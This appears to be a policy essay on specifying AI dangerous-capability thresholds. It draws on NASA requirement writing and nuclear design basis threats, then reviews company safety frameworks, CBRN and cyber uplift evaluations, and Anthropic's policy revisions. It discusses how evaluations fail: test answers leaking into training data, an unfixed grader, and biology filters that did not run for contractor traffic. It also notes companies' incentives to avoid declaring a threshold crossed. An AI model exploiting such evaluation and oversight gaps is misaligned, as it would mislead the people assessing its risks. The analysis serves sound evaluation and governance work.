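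Under NASA's rules, the sentence is not a requirement, because "will" only states a purpose. NASA's list of unverifiable words includes "appropriate" and words ending in "ly", such as "significantly". The sentence also combines three duties: measuring the help, deciding whether it is too much, and acting. A company could do any one of these well while neglecting the others, so the first step is to split the sentence into three statements, labelled CY-1, CY-2 and CY-3.

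The next step is to replace the vague words, using the list from the previous section. A low-skilled actor becomes an adult who has never studied or worked in computer security and has ten working days. A damaging attack becomes one that cuts a hospital off from its patient records for at least 24 hours. Help becomes the difference in success rates between people who have a version of the model that does not refuse and those who have a search engine and the best model anyone could download on January 1, 2026.

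NASA also tells engineers to state what they need, not how to provide it. This rule keeps a threshold from becoming over-specified, as CY-1 would be if it described one route into one hospital software product. CY-1 should name the result, control of the server that holds the records, and leave the practice network to a separate test plan. The team can then build a new practice network every few months without rewriting the threshold.

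Then come the tolerances. A machinist's tolerance describes how far a part may depart from its drawing. In a trial, the uncertainty comes from the limited number of people. With n people in each group, the 95 percent margin around the measured difference is roughly

1.96 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are again the success rates without and with the model. If the rates are 15 and 30 percent, the bracket is 0.3375. The team needs about 519 people per group to measure the difference to within 5 points, and about 130 to measure it to within 10. NASA suggests asking what the worst result would be if a tolerance were two or three times as wide. Here, doubling it saves the team nearly 800 volunteers. In return, CY-2 has to say which end of the range counts. If the cautious end counts, a model clears a 15-point limit only when the measured rise is below about 6 points. With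 130 people per group, a model that gives no help at all would still clear it about nine times in ten.

The three statements now read:

- CY-1. Before general release, the evaluation team shall measure, to within 10 percentage points, how much the model raises the share of participants who gain control of the records server in ten working days.
- CY-2. The evaluation team shall report a crossing if the top of the measured range is 15 points or higher.
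- CY-3. If the team reports a crossing, the company shall keep the model off general release until every safeguard on list S is in place.

| Requirement | How somebody checks it | Values still open |
|---|---|---|
| CY-1 | Test: the trial itself. Inspection: records of who took part and which tools they had | Ten working days (to be resolved) |
| CY-2 | Analysis: an outsider recalculates the range from the data | 15 points (to be resolved) |
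| CY-3 | Inspection: release records. Demonstration: each safeguard works | List S (to be determined) |

Engineers mark a value "to be determined" when nobody has one yet. NASA prefers writers to put in a best estimate, mark it "to be resolved", and record the reason for it, the work that would settle it, who is responsible and by what date. In the last column, ten working days is "to be resolved" because it is a guess about how long a beginner keeps trying, which the team could improve by talking to police officers who have interviewed such people. List S is "to be determined" because the company has not written it.

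The 15 points are the main difficulty. A bridge engineer can derive a load limit from the strength of steel and the weight of trucks. To derive the 15, the team would have to know how many people would attempt such an attack, what society will tolerate, and how often somebody who beats the practice network would also beat a real hospital's. That last quantity is also "to be determined", but the team could start estimating it by hiring professional testers to attack both the practice network and the networks of hospitals that agree to it. Until the team can derive the 15, it is a placeholder, and an honest company would mark it "to be determined" even though it is the most important number in the document.

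### An adversary written down in advance

A bridge requirement can simply specify a wind speed, but someone who wants to sabotage a nuclear power plant will look for its weak points, so the regulator has to describe the attacker. This description, called a design basis threat, covers the outsiders and insiders against whom a site must design and test its protection. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, explains how to write one and includes a blank form. The regulator enters the number of attackers, rates their funding "low" or "high", marks any help from inside as "active" or "passive", and fills in further entries for tools, planning and computer skills.

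The process starts with intelligence about every plausible adversary. Officials drop those who could not cause unacceptable harm and then, more cautiously, those who seem not to want to. They group the rest into types and describe each one. The IAEA warns against building a type out of the most extreme features of different groups, because a single adversary must be able to have the whole combination. Officials adjust the description for policy reasons, such as a safety margin or the cost of protection, and tailor it to particular sites only after these steps.

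Under the guide, officials should not drop an adversary merely because a site's existing security would defeat him. The IAEA reasons that if the description leaves out the attackers whom a fence keeps away, the operator may later see no need for the fence.

The description covers only the attacker. The operator, working with the regulator, then uses it to write attack scenarios for its own site, which specify routes, how long each barrier would delay an intruder, and the chance that a sensor would detect the intruder. The scenarios should include all credible combinations of attacker characteristics, so that no single scenario represents the whole threat.

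For less dangerous material, the regulator can write a less specific description of the adversary, keep it to itself, and tell operators which locks and alarms to install. The IAEA recommends that states consider a full design basis threat for the material and facilities where theft or sabotage would do the most damage, and also where intelligence is too limited to rely on. A full design basis threat costs more because both the regulator and the operator need people skilled enough to use it. It is sensible to tie the amount of detail to the stakes in this way. An AI developer could reasonably write one paragraph about help with small frauds and twenty pages about help with weapons.

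### The American version: an outline and a secret

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979, and plants must defend against them "with high assurance". The outline is public, and eCFR's *Purpose and scope* reproduced it as it stood in July 2026. The attackers in it are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and know enough to find the equipment that matters. They may attack in one group or several, by land or water, with automatic weapons and explosives. An insider may help them passively, by giving information, or actively, by disabling alarms or joining the attack. The outline also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

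It has no numbers. Those are in a more detailed description that the commission sent to plants in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and protects as "safeguards information". *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), has separate public and classified versions for the same reason.

Because the outline of the threat is public but details such as the number of attackers are secret, the public can take part in only some of the decisions. In 2005 Congress ordered the commission to revise the threat through a public rule, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that the commission had to consider 12 factors, including large explosive devices and attackers with a sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates. Anyone could comment on the draft outline. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism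 regulations*, the resulting rule covered attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air. Readers of the outline can see that omission and argue about it, but they cannot tell whether the number of attackers is too low. GAO observed that this secrecy made it hard for the commission to reassure people who doubted that the threat was realistic.

Secrets of this kind also leak. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, says it is well known that the defined threat in the 1990s was a single team of three people with one passive insider. Critics who knew those numbers could object that nineteen men had carried out the September 11 attacks.

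### Mock attacks

The commission tests plants with force-on-force inspections. A professional team tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose loss would let radioactive material escape, while the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live weapons. An inspection usually consists of three mock attacks over three days. By November 2005 the commission had inspected 20 of the 65 sites under the new threat. By 2006 it was moving from inspecting each site every eight years to every three.

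The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. Engineers would call this exercise verification, because it can show that a plant meets the definition but not that the definition is right. A plant that defeats all three mock attacks may still lose to an attacker the definition doesn't cover. GAO reported a partial remedy, in which plants that clearly beat the first two mock attacks could volunteer for one that went beyond the design basis threat, giving them some idea of their margin.

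GAO staff watched three of these inspections. At one, somebody had failed to protect information about the planned scenario, which may have helped the guards perform better. This is a familiar problem in AI evaluation, where a model's training data may include the answers to a test.

### Who decided what was "reasonable"

The most useful part of GAO's audit for anyone writing AI thresholds is its account of how the 2003 numbers were set. The commission's threat assessment staff started from intelligence and chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They decided against a larger number partly because a bigger group would be more likely to attract attention before it struck. In January 2003, before finishing the analysis, they sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties.

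The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to several items in the draft. It argued that a vehicle bomb of the size specified was improbable, and that some plants did not have enough land to put barriers far enough away. The staff cut the bomb to the size the institute had proposed. The institute also estimated that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first, and up to $2 million a year after that. Across 65 sites, that is $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. At the time, the industry said it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001. The staff removed several weapons the institute had objected to, but kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s.

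The commissioners then removed that weapon too, along with another that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use. They also reduced the weight of equipment each attacker could carry. Their summary of the changes gave no reason for leaving out the weapons. In the individual votes, one commissioner classed them as the weapons of an "enemy of the United States", against whom plants have no duty to defend. The commission had adopted that exception in 1967 with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida reactor in mind. Another commissioner agreed that the weapons had become more likely to appear but first wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to deal with them.

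Commission officials told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis of intelligence, not from the industry's complaints. This may be true, and the auditors did not show otherwise. They objected that nobody could tell, because the same staff had analyzed the threat and collected the industry's objections at the same time. The Department of Energy is a partial comparison. It guards some sites with a similar risk of sabotage, used similar intelligence, and arrived at a similar basis for the number of attackers, but it included weapons that the commission left out, so something other than the intelligence probably explains part of the difference.

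GAO objected that "reasonable" had no definition. It did not object to the commissioners' considering what a private security force can manage, which the IAEA's guide also allows. The guide also accepts that cost may lower the assumed abilities of the attackers. GAO recommended written criteria, and commission officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. The word would also have failed NASA's checklist because it was undefined.

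One commissioner proposed keeping the larger vehicle bomb in the definition and exempting plants that lacked the land to defend against it. This was a better idea than shrinking the definition to fit the plants, because every plant would have faced the same written threat and the regulator would have had a list of those that could not defend against it.

### What AI evaluators can and cannot borrow

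The separation of attacker from attack carries over well to AI testing. A developer can fix a profile of the assumed actor for a year, covering skills, money, time and ordinary tools, and have its testers write new scenarios for each test. A leaked scenario then does limited damage, and the result doesn't depend on any single scenario. The rule about existing fences also applies. If a developer drops unskilled hackers from its threat model because its filters currently stop them, it will have no documented reason to keep the filters.

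AI evaluation differs from nuclear security in what it tests. At a power plant, the regulator specifies the attacker and tests the defense. An AI evaluator tests part of the attacker's equipment, so she can specify only what he could do before he had the model and must find out what he can do with it. Her findings may also matter to the nuclear regulator, because the IAEA's form has an entry for attackers who can develop new software tools, and a capable model could give that ability to people who lack it.

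Attacks on nuclear power plants are unusually easy to rehearse because the plants have fences, a short list of equipment that must survive, and guards who can fight mock attackers with laser training weapons in scheduled exercises. A general-purpose AI system has no fixed target, and nobody can rehearse a whole biological attack, so more of an AI evaluator's case depends on validation.

A written definition of an adversary becomes outdated as attackers adapt. The IAEA suggests reviewing it every 12 to 18 months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the threat twice a year, but it revised its definition only twice between the late 1970s and 2006, each time after an incident had shown what was missing. The first revision followed a truck bombing at the World Trade Center and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear site, both in 1993, and the second followed September 11. An AI developer that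 waits for the same kind of evidence will be late more often, because it may release several models in a year and each one can change what the same attacker can do.

Cost is likely to influence threat models more in AI than it did in the nuclear industry in 2003. The nuclear industry had to persuade a regulator that had its own analysts and access to intelligence, and auditors later reviewed the commission's votes. An AI company usually writes its own threat model and pays for the safeguards it requires. The company could borrow GAO's remedy by having one team describe the actor before anyone estimates the cost of stopping that actor. It could then keep separate descriptions of the actor its analysts think plausible and the actor it has decided to defend against, with a reason for every difference. In the commission's case, the second description would have left out two weapons and assumed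 that each attacker carried a lighter load.

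## Reviews of company documents: what broad labels leave undecided

GAO's auditors could read the commissioners' votes, but people outside an AI company can usually read only its safety framework, which defines the company's thresholds, and the report it publishes with each model, which contains test results and a verdict. Since 2024, several reviewers have checked whether the results support the verdict under the company's own wording. Often the same results could have supported the opposite verdict.

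### Three tests of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Under the company's framework at the time, a model was High risk if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat. OpenAI had promised not to release a High model until safeguards had reduced the risk. It rated o1-preview one level lower. It reasoned that creating such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace, and its evidence on those skills came from three multiple-choice tests.

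A test like this can show that a model can't give such help if the test is clearly easier than coaching a beginner through laboratory work and the model clearly fails it. In the first test, the model had to find errors in laboratory instructions, which is probably easier than coaching a beginner. But the model didn't fail. It scored 81 percent, and the test's creators had found that human experts with internet search scored about 79. The second test covered practical know-how that researchers seldom publish. A near-final version of the model scored 69 percent, but OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers could not tell whether that was a good score.

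The model clearly fell short only on the third test, which covered planning multistep experiments. It scored 39 percent, about halfway between guessing (20 percent) and experts (60 percent). But the experts typically needed special software and 10 to 60 minutes per question, so passing this test may well be harder than giving a beginner useful help. Some weapons also don't require the skill it tests.

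None of this shows that o1-preview was dangerous. OpenAI's label did not specify at what stage a beginner would get stuck. The 81 percent score on the first test is alarming if beginners mostly fail because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong, but it means very little if they fail because they are clumsy with equipment. OpenAI was preparing a laboratory study that might have helped to settle this, but it released the model before the study was finished. To its credit, it published enough for outsiders to notice the problem.

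### High scores that nobody could interpret

By the middle of 2025, models were passing most tests of this kind. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared the published biology tests of eight AI companies and found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had overtaken human experts on most of the public question sets.

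Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on these tests is reassuring but a high one is very hard to interpret. The tests hardly measure manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, two bottlenecks that skeptics stress. A skeptic and a worried biologist can therefore see the same near-perfect score and keep their opinions, because they disagree about which stage stops an amateur and the company hasn't taken a position on that.

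They also looked at a test that came closer to measuring uplift. Anthropic had asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a model. The internet group scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set the level of "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline, or 125 percent. Anthropic did not specify whether scores could go above 100 percent. If they could not, no model could have reached that level.

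The results were 2.53 times the baseline for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, or about 63 and 43 percent. If the threshold had been "at least double", only Opus 4 would have met it, and if it had been "at least 15 percentage points more", both would have. Neither met the published threshold, and perhaps neither could have. These numbers were meant to inform a label about whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and all three thresholds are possible readings of "significantly".

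Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely right to add stronger safeguards to Opus 4. Anthropic had asked whether it could clearly rule out the danger, and on this evidence it couldn't. A vague label can still lead to a sensible decision if the company treats doubt as a reason for caution rather than as permission to proceed.

Other reports from that period have similar gaps. OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated the same model's score as about 0.72 after allowing it several attempts.

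### A marking scheme for model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned complaints like these into a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. As in the two-team test described earlier, they asked five people to mark the same two reports using a late draft, and then clarified the wording.

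Several of the criteria would have helped readers of the o1-preview report. A company has to name the type of actor, the type of weapon and the AI capability it is worried about. For full marks, it also has to state which scores would show that the capability is present or absent, explain why, and say whether it chose those scores before running the test. Under a separate criterion, it has to state what result would have changed its conclusion. Mowshowitz could not find this information for Mythos 5.2.

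The model answer describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. Human novices score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test, so a lower score is strong evidence that the AI system lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has the ability, and the company must test further. The company commits to this interpretation before it sees the result.

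*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found useful details in each report that the other two lacked, but all three were weak on sample questions and on listing the conditions the company used to get the model's best performance. These were among the most detailed reports available, so an average report would probably do worse.

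McCaslin and colleagues grade only how companies report their tests, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Twelve frameworks, and few numbers

Even a well-written model report has to apply whatever threshold the company has adopted. Researchers at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 percent, for the December 2025 ratings in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best answer to every criterion would have scored 54.

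Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" or, in Amazon's case, "material uplift", without saying how much uplift would qualify. No company stated the risk it would accept in terms of both the severity and the probability of harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say what probability of that would be too high.

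These scores should be read with care. The raters based their ideal on industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, so a low score partly reflects how demanding the ideal is. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. And the raters judged only the commitments written in the frameworks. A company may have a precise internal criterion that it doesn't publish, or may publish a precise one and ignore it. Outsiders can't tell whether either is happening, which is a fair reason to mark a company down if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold it to account.

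### The wordings side by side

Two papers from July 2026 compare companies' thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and looks for a minimum that all three could share. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) splits the thresholds of five companies into elements. Most of the team behind the second paper worked at Amazon, and their list of elements follows Amazon's wording closely, so Amazon's good result is not surprising.

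The table compares the thresholds for help with known weapons. Companies revise these texts often, so each column has a date.

| | OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic, lower threshold (April 2026) | Amazon (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Novice" | "Low to medium resourced" | "Basic technical backgrounds" | "Non-subject matter expert" |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | None in the threshold sentence | Publicly available research and tools |
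| Stages | Creating the threat | Development, preparation, execution | Create or obtain, and deploy | Produce and deploy |
| Harm | A known biological or chemical threat | "Severe scale" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | A CBRN weapon, with no size |
| Reliability | None | None | None | "Reliably" |

Anterola and colleagues think that the three thresholds they quote mean roughly the same thing, though they concede that the agreement is only textual. Even the texts agree less than they seem to, because OpenAI and Anthropic describe the actor's knowledge, while Google DeepMind describes the actor's resources. One team could recruit a millionaire who never studied science as its novice, another could recruit an unemployed biochemist as its poorly resourced actor, and both would be following a published threshold.

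The baselines differ even more. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta's 2026 document includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI in its baseline. Suppose beginners succeed 10 percent of the time with the tools of 2021, 40 percent with existing AI models, and 45 percent with a new model. The uplift is 35 percentage points with OpenAI's baseline, the tools of 2021, and 5 with Meta's. OpenAI's baseline has the advantage of a fixed date.

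Cyber thresholds have even less in common. Amazon describes an actor with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security, who has to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. OpenAI's High threshold describes what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", without specifying an actor or a baseline. Google DeepMind instead asks whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Meta's 2025 framework lists outcomes, such as breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish. It uses black-market prices for comparison and requires attack skills that work "reliably", a condition missing from its weapons thresholds.

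The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The effect became visible in April, when two new models attempted the same 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, and no threshold in Anthropic's policy applied. Anthropic could still add safeguards voluntarily, but nothing it had written down required them.

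*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review from the University of California, Berkeley, examined the cyber thresholds of companies that had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments to publish such thresholds. It found five common faults. Three are gaps like those in the table: vague words such as "material", unclear baselines, and no indication of whether the assumed attacker is a beginner or an expert.

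The fourth fault is that companies use yes-or-no cut-offs instead of probabilities. I only half agree, because a company eventually has to decide yes or no, though the reasoning before the cut-off does need probabilities. A rule like "at least 30 percent of participants succeed" combines a probability with a cut-off. The last fault is too much focus on novel and spectacular attacks, which lets a company overlook a model that makes ordinary attacks much more common. This is over-specification, and it occurs in the same documents as the vague words. A threshold can define the target in detail, such as a fully patched network, without defining the attacker.

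A few companies have used numbers. Magic, a small developer, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, who has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This is more specific than what most of its larger competitors have written, although it leaves "substantial" undefined. Magic's framework scored 11 percent in SaferAI's ratings, which cover much more than thresholds. A 2023 OpenAI draft would have counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

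### Filling in the blanks

Gupta and colleagues also give an example of a company making its broad label specific. They ran a trial of an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote attack plans that were never carried out. For the actor, they required some college-level study in the relevant science but no finished degree. The baseline was an ordinary search engine, and the harm was at least 100 casualties. The nuclear part had no education minimum and was about smuggling material instead of casualties.

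They also defined "material" uplift. On at least one measure of plan quality, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the scale. It also had to appear in two comparisons, one where people wrote a plan with the model from the start and one where they used it to improve a plan they already had. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones came from model users.

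| Domain | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift | Estimated chance that the plan delivers | Bar for "reliable", from past plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% | 17% |

All the plans came from one model, but whether that model counts as dangerous depends on the company's criterion. If the company worries about expert-level instruction and uses the 10 percent threshold that Gupta and colleagues chose, the model counts as dangerous in all four domains. If it requires most of the instruction to be expert-level, the model counts as dangerous in two domains, and if it requires material uplift, in one.

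The result depends just as much on the meaning of "reliably." Gupta and colleagues based their bars on records of past plots. Of 42 radiological plots, 3 got as far as using the weapon, so the bar is 7 percent, and the model's 23 percent is well above it. But few people would call a plan reliable if it fails about three times in four. "More often than not" is closer to the ordinary meaning of "reliably," and by that standard the model would not have crossed the threshold in any domain.

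Other numbers would also have been reasonable, and the grades are experts' guesses about plans that nobody tried, but readers can at least see which choice produced the verdict. Amazon responded to its result by adding safeguards for radiological misuse before wider release, and it reported that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

### Two defenses of broad wording

It is reasonable for companies to leave some things open, because evidence changes quickly. If a company had set its threshold at beating experts on a 2023 question set, model after model would have crossed it for reasons that had little to do with weapons. Gupta and colleagues expect their scoring rules and threshold values to need recalibration as models improve. Anthropic had the opposite problem. Before it rewrote its novel-weapons threshold, the wording was so broad that, read literally, it would have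 covered many existing models.

This is a good argument for keeping test scores out of a framework, but not for leaving out the actor, the baseline or the harm level, which go out of date much more slowly. OpenAI has kept a baseline of 2021 tools without obvious difficulty. A company could put those items in its framework and publish the deciding scores shortly before each round of tests, which is close to what McCaslin and colleagues ask for.

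Companies that revise their commitments also need to record why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several commitments had weakened without any explanation, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. For example, xAI's draft framework included specific cyber thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded them, and in August it left them out of the final framework. xAI may have learned that the thresholds were badly chosen, but it gave readers no way to check.

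The second defense is that capabilities are much easier to measure than risk. Anterola and colleagues provide good evidence for this, although they had hoped to convert every company's misuse threshold into expected harm per year. For cyberattacks, they started from about $500 billion in annual damage worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they decided the evidence was too thin to support any figure. The cyber minimum they proposed is a capability test, the same 32-step attack, and they say it would stand even if all the dollar figures changed.

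A company can reasonably use a capability as its trigger, but even easily measured scores have to be connected to a stage, an actor and a comparison group. The three o1-preview tests measured capabilities, and their results were inconclusive because nobody had made those connections.

Even a narrow capability rule can leave the number of test attempts unspecified. Anterola and colleagues would trigger safeguards when a model's completion rate on the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. They intend this to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, but a single success is always enough to put the lower end of that kind of interval above zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of triggering safeguards in 10 attempts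 and a 92 percent chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues rightly want evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, but they do not propose one.

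## Case histories: decisions made when a threshold could not be applied

A rule about the number of attempts helps a company only if its threshold already leads to a test. Several times in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could not tell whether a finished model had crossed a written threshold. Sometimes they added the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic also rewrote two of its thresholds.

### Opus 4 and the burden of proof

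In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it had reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to build known weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the possibility.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the first edition of this safety framework, from 2023, the company checked for such capabilities with tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped those tests in October 2024 and required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold.

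Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 shifted the burden of proof from showing danger to showing safety. Suppose a trial measures an uplift of 12 points, with a margin of 10 either way, and the threshold is 15 points. The true uplift could be anywhere from 2 to 22. A company that acts only on proof of danger will do nothing, because the bottom of the range is below 15. A company that demands proof of safety will add safeguards, because the top is above 15, and it would do the same if the threshold were 10 or 20. A company can therefore take precautions without agreement on the exact threshold, and Anthropic did not have to define "significantly" before it released Opus 4.

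Anthropic still had to decide how far below the threshold a model had to be for release without these safeguards. Some doubt remains about every model, and Anthropic had released its earlier models without the safeguards, so it must have thought they were far enough below the threshold. No published number separated those models from Opus 4.

Anthropic gave up the more specific rules because it concluded, after its first year under the policy, that it needed more flexibility. The October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists four lapses from that year. The company finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy that named them. It left out some basic elicitation techniques, and in one domain its tests could not establish the promised safety buffer of a sixfold increase in scale. All four lapses concerned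 how and when to run tests, and none came from describing an actor, a baseline or a harm level too precisely. They are a good reason to keep test procedures out of a policy, but they do little to justify leaving the threat model vague.

Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the threat model behind its decision was specific enough to show where protection was needed. In the same month, the company removed some insiders from the list of people its security had to stop. It explained that the danger with known weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that a general method of defeating the filters was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's files.

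OpenAI took the same approach to ChatGPT agent two months later. In August 2026 it slowed the release of Astra because it had doubts about the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### What precaution costs

Some of the burden falls on scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of a blood-pressure drug that came out of research on snake venom, and adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A filter that stops those attackers will also stop some drug developers. If the model never had the dangerous ability, those developers lose their time for nothing, and nobody finds out because the company has stopped trying to determine whether the model has it.

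The tests also become less reliable over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, includes an automated test related to known biological weapons. The grading script passed Opus 4.8 on seven of ten items and Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, on none. Anthropic thinks the script wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by the stronger model. It had not repaired the test, because it already applies the safeguards to its leading models by default and preferred to work on tests for the next threshold. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means Anthropic is no longer carefully collecting the evidence it would need to relax the safeguards.

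Precaution also relies heavily on the safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters had not run on traffic from outside contractors, who rate and test its models, between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A later search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, giving large numbers of people an unfiltered model was the danger Anthropic had described in May 2025. For these users, Anthropic had no finding that the models were safe and lacked the safeguards that made such a finding unnecessary elsewhere.

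Applying safeguards without being sure they were required worked for Opus 4 partly because the safeguards were ready. A company will find it harder to do the same when the next level requires a pause or protection against foreign intelligence services. Anthropic's policy used to imply that it would pause if it could not implement the required measures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports the company's own argument that such burdensome requirements gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

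Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the implied pause and turned the most expensive measures into recommendations for the whole industry. If a model now crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying pathways. Admitting a crossing now has milder consequences for the company, which ought to make its verdicts more candid, but a candid verdict also leads to less protection than before. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise that the company would not honor. They also worried that other companies would use it as an excuse.

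### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Until May 2026, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors" (for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing) make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

That wording did not specify a baseline or an amount of help. Read literally, it could apply to any model that saved an expert team a few months on such a project, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's models could plausibly do that. Chemists who tested Mythos Preview found it good at pulling together the scientific literature, which would save an attacker time, but it also made errors that would lead to failure. Anthropic nevertheless placed Mythos Preview below CB-2, citing the model's weakness at open-ended scientific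 reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones.

Version 3.3 of the policy took effect on May 26, 2026. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Two days later, Anthropic printed the old and new definitions side by side in the Opus 4.8 system card, with four footnotes to the new one. The table breaks down both definitions by the six items that a pass-fail criterion needs.

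| | Before (version 3.1) | After (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top programs |
| Baseline | None | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Stages | Make or obtain, and deploy | The whole route from design to deployment |
| Harm level | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
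| Access conditions | None | None |
| Decision rule | "Significantly help" | Does work that would otherwise take one of a small number of leading specialists, "e.g., hundreds" |

The description of the team helps, because two evaluators recruiting "recent PhDs from top programs" would end up with similar people. Anthropic adds that it has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual threat actors, which discourages testers from imagining a state with unlimited money.

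The baseline now has a fixed date, so a series of small improvements can no longer slip past it.

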